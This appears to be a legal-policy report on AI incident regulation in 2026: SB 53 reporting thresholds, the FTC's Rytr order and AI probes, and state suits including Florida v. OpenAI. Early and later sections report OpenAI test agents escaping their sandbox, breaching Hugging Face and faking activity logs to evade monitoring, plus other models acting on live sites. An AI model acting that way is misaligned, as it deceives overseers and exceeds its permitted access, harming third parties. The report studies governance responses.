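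The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage applies here too. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model that had evaded its developer is the right type of event, but it caused far too little damage to qualify. These limits were deliberate, since the Assembly analysis lists the narrowing of some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" among the late changes.

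The remaining category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." OpenAI had to report the breach only if it met all these conditions.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything from OpenAI or may have just used every available means to finish the task. The evidence of deception is stronger now. In late August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published the findings of an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. According to Mission Local, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers rely on these logs to see what their agents are doing, so faking them looks very much like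 deception aimed at monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that software can't deceive anyone unless it intends to.

The act's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior," which in context means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception. The agents first accessed the internet in May, during training, which was not an evaluation.

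Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities could make its mistakes more serious, and a breach with limited financial losses falls far short of mass injury. But the category could also be read to depend on the danger an incident reveals rather than the damage it does. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company, and OpenAI took days to notice. Similar agents inside a hospital network could do far more harm. Still, the act does not give a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, and a court would want evidence connecting this breach to a disaster on the scale the act describes.

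At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold." He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings and before OpenAI gave its fuller account. The office's view also does not bind Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI probably still has the better argument, but its position is weaker than it was in July.

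A report might have added little anyway. It needs to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027. OpenAI voluntarily told the public much more than that. European law was clearer in this case. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable there, and OpenAI did inform the European regulator.

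### Models below the compute threshold

The duty to report covers only frontier models, and some very capable models may not legally qualify. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its source was *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post published on 4 December 2026 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026).

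SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change. That doesn't bring these Claude models within the law, because Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on Twitter. FPF found that New York and Illinois also set the threshold at 10²⁶, so a model that stays below it with all its training counted is probably outside their definitions too. It is unclear how to treat a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs, because SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the larger model.

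Anthropic is probably still covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement was about only most of the models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, guessed that the powerful Mythos and Fable models exceeded the threshold. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents apply model by model. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped and injured someone, SB 53 would only "encourage" Anthropic to report it. A developer that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under the act, however large its revenue.

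When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he raised the related concern that a law covering only "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public false confidence, but the law he signed a year later also relies on a compute threshold. Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins and know which rules will apply, but outsiders have more trouble checking it. For example, Nesov estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one group of Claude models, then lowered the estimate after Kaplan's post.

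SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. But it cannot change the definitions itself, and the act does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

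SB 53's whistleblower rules refer to any "foundation model," a broad term for general-purpose models that has no compute threshold. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore be protected for reporting a catastrophic danger from a smaller model, even though the company itself would not have to report that danger. Legislators could close this gap simply by using the same term in the incident-reporting rules.

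### Alleged violations

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the dispute concerns a framework OpenAI published in May, in which the company said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The documents released with the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

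OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the May document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project replies that the older policy does not include an assessment of loss of control. Even if OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, that would not be a complete answer, because SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the assessments it makes under its framework in its transparency report.

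Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, about two hours of revenue. Bonta appears to have filed no penalty suit under SB 53 by early December 2026. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the act includes no systematic check on compliance. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction because outsiders compared a published promise with published documents. A vague promise would have made that comparison impossible, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

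### Proposals to widen incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on what officials could learn from an incident. A company would have to report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify. They argue that the present definition makes reporting depend on facts that officials often need a report to establish, such as whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous.

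They also want more information about unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. SB 53's rules on internal use already cover these models in part, but only a release triggers a transparency report. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but it may not cover an escape that doesn't breach a third party's security. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

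New rulemaking and investigative powers would support these changes. With rulemaking power, an agency could adjust the list of reportable events as the technology changes, without waiting for a new statute. New York's agency has some of this power, but California's can make rules only about which federal reporting standards a company may follow instead of the state's. Investigative powers would let officials demand details after a serious incident, such as how secure the test environment was and whether staff had seen warning signs. METR and Redwood, by contrast, had to accept OpenAI's conditions. They examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it responded.

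One objection to reporting rules is that a company in an emergency needs its engineers to contain the problem, not write reports. Arnold and Llerena would accept a brief notice at first, with details later, and periodic reports for less urgent events. Stronger security costs more than reporting. OpenAI said its improved protections took "substantial engineering work" (Fortune, 2026), and smaller competitors might not be able to afford them. Legislators could limit that problem by applying security rules only to companies above a revenue threshold, as SB 53 does with most of its duties.

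Confidentiality is harder to settle. A detailed report may contain trade secrets or describe a software flaw that other attackers could use. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for clear secrecy rules but object that some state laws stop officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even with federal agencies responsible for national security. SB 53 expressly lets California share incident reports with the federal government but has no similar provision for summaries of internal-use risk.

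They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a company is not punished for looking for problems. Companies would probably then report near misses more candidly. But victims and prosecutors cannot use an anonymous report to identify the company responsible, so reports of incidents that harm outsiders would have to name the developer.

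## The FTC's Rytr order and the limits of federal consumer protection

Congress has not passed a counterpart to SB 53, so the federal agency with the broadest reach over AI companies is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its main statute dates from 1914 and covers most for-profit businesses. In 2024 the FTC used that statute against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool, because of what customers could do with the tool. A year later, under new leadership, the agency decided that the facts it had alleged did not show Rytr had broken the law.

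### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. A company that falsely advertises its chatbot as "checked by doctors" breaks the law even if every answer the chatbot gives is right.

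The FTC can treat a practice as unfair even if the company made no false claim. Under the act's three-part test, the practice must injure consumers substantially or be likely to, consumers must have no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits to them or to competition must not outweigh it. In the invented case of the man who took ten times his dose of heart medicine, two weeks in hospital is a substantial injury. The company would reply that he could have read the label, and that its chatbot helps millions of other people. The FTC would do better to challenge the missing dose check than the whole chatbot, because consumers gain little from the lack of a check.

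The word "likely" lets the FTC act before anyone is hurt, which a negligence plaintiff cannot do. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the man could not sue under it.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr's service offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and story plots. Its "Testimonial & Review" option wrote product reviews. The FTC's 2024 *Complaint* describes a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo." The tool produced a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. The user had supplied none of those details, so the FTC argued that such a review would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted it.

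The FTC also relied on the number of reviews some subscribers had generated. Twenty-four had generated more than 10,000 each. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The complaint's first charge was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. This doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold falsely labeled "wool" clothing to shops. The court held the manufacturer responsible for misleading shoppers, even though the shops knew the labels were false. The second charge was unfairness. The FTC's majority said that the review tool had almost no legitimate use and was likely to flood the market with fake reviews that shoppers could not recognize, taking sales from honest businesses.

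Rytr settled, and the FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by three votes to two. The order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. The Federal Register's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) summarizes the terms, which also included compliance reports and record-keeping. The order would normally have lasted 20 years. It required no payment, although Rytr had earned $3.8 million from its whole service in one year.

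The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that Rytr had not misled anyone, and that a tool with both honest and dishonest uses is not deceptive in itself. If it were, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could sell video recorders even though some buyers would use them to infringe copyright.

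Holyoak focused on unfairness. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any Rytr draft that someone had posted. She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. For example, someone reviewing dog shampoo might read the draft's line about shedding, remember that their own dog now sheds more, and correct the draft, making the review more useful. Even if Rytr had broken the law, she wrote, a complete ban on review tools went too far.

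Her example is plausible for a person writing one review, but not for a subscriber who generates 83,000. The majority did not strictly need to show that a review had been posted, since the statute covers injury that is only likely. Still, the complaint was weaker without a single published example. The FTC can demand records from companies, and it could have searched online for the reviews that Rytr's heaviest users generated.

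### Why the Commission set the order aside

Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, and in March President Trump removed the two remaining Democratic commissioners. In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The FTC canceled the Rytr order on 22 December, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action to carry out the plan. The commission, which normally has five members, then had only two, Ferguson and fellow Republican Mark Meador. Rytr consented, so nobody in the proceeding argued for keeping the order.

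In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners accepted that a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive in at least three situations: when it supplies misleading marketing material, when it sells something inherently deceptive, or when it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law. They found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these. Rytr's records showed that some users generated thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using them to deceive. On unfairness, they found that the complaint did not adequately allege likely injury, and noted that it described a benefit, the ability to write a review quickly.

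The rule about knowledge matters most for other AI developers. A general-purpose model is rarely inherently deceptive, but the company that sells it may keep detailed records of how customers use it. If those records showed a customer running a fraud and the company kept serving that customer, the FTC could bring a case even on Ferguson's reading of the law. The rule also gives companies some reason not to monitor their customers closely, although "reason to know" limits how far willful ignorance would protect them.

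No court ruled on the Rytr case, so the 2025 decision is the Commission's own interpretation of Section 5, and later commissioners could adopt a different one. Ferguson had held his view since before the AI Action Plan existed, and it has support in older cases, but reopening a finished settlement was still a policy choice. The commissioners also promised to keep pursuing companies that lie about what their AI can do, and cited the agency's January 2025 order against DoNotPay. That company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and it paid $193,000 to settle.

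### What a first-time offender faces

Suppose a company with a clean record sells an AI counseling app for $10 a month. Its advertisements falsely say that therapists have tested the app. In one year 50,000 people subscribe, and the company takes in $6 million.

Before 2021 the FTC could have used Section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask a federal judge to make the company return the money. That section mentions only injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something), but lower courts had long read it to allow refunds too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading and reversed a $1.27 billion award against a payday lending business. After that, the FTC could use Section 13(b) to get an order to stop the false advertising, but not to recover money.

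The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route. It would first have to win a case in its own administrative court, and the company could appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The FTC would then have to file a second case before a federal judge and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An invented test by therapists would probably meet that standard, and subscribers might get back up to $6 million. Refunds would be much harder to win from a developer that had honestly but carelessly judged its model to be safe. Because this route takes years, the FTC often settles instead, sometimes without refunds, as with Rytr.

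The company would normally face no civil penalty for this first violation, unless it had broken a specific FTC rule, such as the one on children's online privacy, or the FTC had previously notified it that the practice was illegal. Once the company is under an order, it can be penalized for each violation of that order, up to a maximum of $53,088 in 2025. If it repeated its false claim to 1,000 new subscribers and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would be about $53 million, though the court could award far less. Much of the value of an FTC order therefore comes from the penalties it allows for later violations, which Rytr no longer faces.

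Congress could restore the FTC's power to seek refunds in court. The House passed a bill to do so in July 2021, but the Senate did not. The FTC could also write a rule against a particular AI practice, which would let it seek penalties for a first violation. Its rule on fake reviews took effect in October 2024, shortly after it filed the Rytr complaint. But rulemaking under Section 5 is slow, and the agency must usually show that the practice is widespread. That would be difficult for something as new as an escaping test agent.

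### The inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, what they tell parents, and how they make money from keeping users engaged.

The orders rely on Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. Companies that receive an order must answer it. The study usually leads to a public report, which can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The FTC can open a case if the answers suggest a violation, but the study itself cannot force a company to change its chatbot or compensate a family.

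### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC's 2026 investigation is more serious because it looks for violations by particular companies. It covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September, two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. The breach did not prompt the investigation, which began before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

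On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, similar to subpoenas, of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies that it did not name (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). At that point the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not charged anyone.

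A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The FTC may eventually close the investigation, settle or bring a case. Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case. If a company told customers that its safeguards were strong while its staff knew otherwise, the FTC would not need a new legal theory. On 29 September leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own development. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive and could try the same argument with a broken safety pledge, though it would have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers.

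Unfairness is harder to apply to the breaches themselves. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel company Wyndham for careless data security, after hackers stole guests' payment details and caused millions of dollars in fraud. In the OpenAI case the known victim was another technology company, and nobody has reported comparable losses to consumers. Unfairness is even harder to apply to an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that none were processed and that the department said its systems were never compromised. Officials were alarmed, but it is hard to name a consumer the applications hurt.

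If the FTC did win, it would need to write a precise order. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to contain test agents "reasonably" could fail for the same reason.

How the FTC uses its discretion is separate from these legal limits. Ferguson has said AI companies are trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors, but he also agrees that companies should not release unsafe systems. Anthropic has warned investors it expects disproportionate government scrutiny. The October demands for testimony are weak evidence of disproportionate scrutiny because people at other companies also received them.

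### Other federal bodies

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous household products and fine companies that fail to report them. But its statute defines a consumer product as an "article" that people use in or around the home, at school or in recreation. A talking toy with a chatbot inside clearly qualifies. It is unsettled whether apps and websites do, and the commission would probably have to persuade a court that they do before it could force a chatbot off the market. Other safety regulators, such as the federal road safety agency, cover only their own industries.

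The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has far more expertise in advanced models. It tests them under voluntary agreements with developers but has no general power to block a release, order a repair or fine a company. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary guidance with two security agencies in October 2026 on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training.

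The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, has taken a more forceful tone, calling its October demand for incident reports a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). But the group has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members can still use the powers of the agencies they run, which for Ferguson means Section 5 and its weak penalties for a first offense.

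## Florida v. OpenAI and other actions by state attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws that resemble Section 5, and many of them can seek penalties for a first violation. By late October 2026 Florida and Iowa had sued OpenAI, and Alabama and California had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face breach. Florida has gone furthest by asking a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

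### Why the states are so active

Florida's main consumer law, the Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, bans unfair, deceptive and unconscionable practices in almost any trade. The attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses before filing suit. The state can sue for court orders, compensation for consumers and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state can win a penalty without identifying a particular person who believed a false claim and lost money.

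If 3,000 of the counseling app's 50,000 subscribers lived in Florida and a court counted each sale as a violation, the maximum penalty for falsely advertising that therapists had tested the app would be $30 million, five times the company's annual revenue. The FTC could normally get no penalty for the same first offense. A judge could award far less than the maximum, and the two sides would probably argue at length over how to count violations.

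States have used such laws against technology companies before. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of facial recognition. The same year Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a small company that sold hospitals AI summaries of patient records. Pieces had advertised a very low error rate. It paid nothing but agreed to explain its accuracy figures and warn customers about known risks.

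Most state attorneys general also have a political reason to take up cases that worry parents, because voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Unlike a member of a commission, an attorney general can take up a case without colleagues' votes.

### Florida's complaint

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court of Highlands County. The complaint contains ten counts and names five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its central accusation is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

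Four counts rely on the consumer law, and one of them concerns advertising. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for help with health care, car repairs and running a farm, and told parents that it "helps keep teens safe by default." Altman likened GPT-5 to a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida says the advertisements left out how often ChatGPT is wrong. OpenAI can reply that the law tolerates vague boasts and that ChatGPT shows users a notice that it can make mistakes. The promise to parents is probably the state's best evidence because it is harder to dismiss as a boast.

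In two more counts, Florida alleges that the product's design is unfair and unconscionable. It says that the free version has no age check, that some features encourage compulsive use, and that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing to launch it a day before a Google release. The fourth count concerns data from children under 13. Its standard comes from the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which applies when a company aims a service at children or has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. Florida infers that knowledge largely from widespread reports that young children use chatbots, but a court may want proof that OpenAI knew about particular children's accounts.

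The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. Florida needs them because its consumer law does not cover claims for personal injury or death, and the worst harms in the complaint are deaths. These include two killings at Florida State University in 2025, the killings of two University of South Florida students in 2026, and the suicide of Adam Raine, a California teenager. The state can still cite these deaths as evidence that OpenAI's practices were unfair, but to win damages for them it has to use tort law and show that the state itself suffered a loss.

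Florida precedent makes it difficult for governments to recover the cost of public services by suing companies. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gun makers for negligence, defective design and nuisance. An appeals court held that the county could not recover the cost of its emergency services unless the legislature had expressly allowed it. Attorney General James Uthmeier has broader powers than a county, including statutory authority to sue over nuisances, but he may face the same objection to some of the money he wants.

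Florida courts can hold an executive personally liable under the consumer law if he took part in a deceptive practice or controlled it. The state alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. But Altman lives in California, and Florida's courts generally lack jurisdiction over an executive who merely ran a company from another state, except in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. A court could therefore dismiss the claims against him early even if the case against OpenAI continues.

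Uthmeier said he wanted to see the defendants "opening up their checkbook" and adding parental controls, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. He had also opened a criminal investigation in April over the Florida State shooting. When his office announced the civil suit, it said that investigation was ongoing.

### A summer in federal court

OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon was to oversee it, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida had tried to prevent this by disclaiming every federal claim and citing the children's privacy act only as a standard for judging unfairness under state law. The state called OpenAI's grounds for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous," and said the move was an attempt at delay (Mealey's, 14 July).

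By 10 September the federal court had sent the case back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) gives two reasons. The court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and "complete preemption," the rare situation in which federal law replaces a state claim entirely, did not apply.

The ruling decided only where the case would be heard. OpenAI can still argue in state court that the children's privacy act overrides part of Florida's claim, because the act bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *Jones v. Google* (2023), holding that states may enforce duties that match the federal ones. The Florida judge does not have to follow that decision but might well find it persuasive.

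### The request to halt new models

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and require it to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. OpenAI also could not collect data from children under 13 without parental consent and other protections, or misrepresent how safe and accurate ChatGPT is. The state also objects to the chatbot's use of first-person language and its tendency to prolong conversations.

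As evidence of danger, the state cited the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the RubyGems software service, attempted hacks of US government websites and unauthorized access to an Australian government health site. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm.

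Uthmeier also used Altman's own statements in favor of slowing down. The state told the court that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company." That reply is reasonable, because a company can support a rule for everyone without agreeing to stop while its competitors continue. A court also needs a probable violation of law, whatever Altman has said in public.

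The judge does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December 2026. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when the state filed the request. The company resumed training on 1 October, so the pause is no longer a reason to consider the request unnecessary.

### What a court would need to find

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the party requesting it is substantially likely to win, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and has no other adequate remedy, such as money, and if the order would serve the public interest. Courts elsewhere apply similar tests. When a man asked a Vermont court to block software updates that he said would destroy four AI "entities," the court called such relief extraordinary in its decision.

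Florida has an advantage over that man because its courts often presume irreparable harm when the government is enforcing a law that protects the public. The parties would therefore argue mostly about whether the state is likely to win and whether the order fits the violation.

An order against misleading advertising would fit well, since the consumer law bans such advertising. So would an order on children's data, if the state can prove actual knowledge. A halt to development would fit badly, because training a model does not mislead anyone in Florida, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a product on sale there. Uthmeier's best answer is that the complaint lists inadequate safety testing among OpenAI's unfair practices. But that passage is about a product OpenAI offers to consumers, and Florida filed the complaint before the breach became public. The state could amend it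 to cover agents that escape during tests, but would still have to connect them to consumers in Florida.

*Penelas* is a problem here too, because the appeals court refused to let Miami-Dade regulate the gun industry through an injunction that would have made manufacturers redesign their products. Trial judges throughout Florida must follow that decision unless another Florida appeals court has disagreed. To order independent guardrails, a judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and which tests are sufficient, because Florida's rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

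### Development outside Florida

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but a state court with jurisdiction over a company can order it to act in another state, so the company's location alone does not defeat the request. The harder issue is whether Florida law can govern how a California company trains a model that it may never offer in Florida.

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden it. OpenAI would cite *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Supreme Court said that a state may not directly control commerce wholly outside its borders. Florida would cite *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The court said that a law is not suspect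 merely because it has large effects in other states.

The pork decision gives Florida limited help, because California regulated only pork sold in California. Farmers could still raise pigs however they liked for other markets, whereas an order against developing models would stop OpenAI from developing them for any market. Florida could probably defend a narrower order that barred OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an outside body had tested it. OpenAI might then withhold the model from Florida or have it tested for everyone. But that order would not address agents escaping from internal tests, the danger that most of the September evidence concerns.

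### Speech objections

The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so OpenAI has little basis for a free-speech objection to the part of the request that concerns it. The requested ban on use by minors is much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because children have free-speech rights. Teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and news as well as for conversations that might be dangerous, and a complete ban would cut off all of these uses.

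Two recent rulings give Florida some support. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check ages, and that November a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its law keeping children under 14 off some social media while an appeal continued. But the Texas law covered material that is obscene for minors, and Florida's law targets particular addictive features. A judge who took the danger seriously could order age checks, parental controls or limits on those features, and that order would be easier to defend on appeal than a broader one.

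Florida's request about first-person language raises the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. If they are, a court would need a strong justification to bar a chatbot from using the word "I". Florida argues that the word falsely suggests a human being. OpenAI can reply that hardly any users think ChatGPT is a person, although Florida's case is stronger for young children.

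### Responses to the Hugging Face breach

Other states have so far concentrated on gathering evidence. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, gives the sequence:

- On 3 August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all records of the breach. They wrote that the public facts already pointed to possible breaches of state and federal law, among them privacy and consumer-protection statutes.
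- On 20 August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents, data and information about the breach.
- In early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. On 30 September he served a subpoena and described his inquiry as covering "incidents," in the plural.

The August letter could not compel OpenAI to hand anything over, but if a case follows, a court can punish the company for destroying evidence after such a warning. A court can enforce a subpoena, though OpenAI can contest its scope. A subpoena also lets the state get internal messages without first surviving a motion to dismiss, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to wait for discovery. If those messages showed that staff expected the agents to enter other companies' systems, they would help fill the gap in LASST's case about what OpenAI knew.

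Bonta is also in a better legal position than LASST. Under the same Unfair Competition Law, he need not show that he lost money or property, and he can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. He still has to prove an unlawful or unfair practice, so the difficulty of proving knowledge under the computer-access law remains. He alone can seek penalties under SB 53. Because OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, he and Delaware's attorney general have powers over its charitable assets that other attorneys general lack. In October 2025 both obtained safety commitments from OpenAI before allowing it to restructure. Those commitments predate the breach and did not settle any claim about it.

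Iowa's suit seems closer to Florida's than to these investigations. In the title of her announcement, which Dempsey links to, Attorney General Brenna Bird described it as a case about "deceiving Iowa parents and Iowans." The natural basis for such a case is Iowa's consumer-fraud statute, which allows penalties of up to $40,000 per violation. For many claims under the statute, the state can get an injunction without proving that anyone relied on a false statement or that the company meant to deceive. Iowa therefore has less to prove than a parent suing over one child's injury, provided it can identify specific false or misleading statements.

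By early December 2026, none of these suits or investigations appears to have produced a penalty, a settlement or an order restricting OpenAI. The only significant ruling returned Florida's case to state court.

### Limits of state enforcement

An attorney general's office also has to handle cases involving opioid makers, landlords and telephone scams, and few offices employ people who can judge whether a developer contained a test properly. Florida's filings suggest that it depends heavily on outsiders for evidence. The complaint draws largely on news reports, academic studies and other people's lawsuits, and in September the state relied on OpenAI's disclosures and an Axios article published two days earlier. Subpoenas can produce better evidence, such as logs, but the state still needs people who can interpret it. States can share experts and costs by working together, as they did in the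 opioid cases, although a large coalition takes time to agree on terms.

Florida has also hired Keller Postman, a private firm that represented Texas against Meta, and three of the firm's lawyers appear on the complaint beside the state's own. States often pay such firms a share of any money recovered. That lets a small office sue a rich defendant, but it may also encourage the lawyers to favor a large payment over changes to the product, which can benefit the public more but earn the firm no fee.

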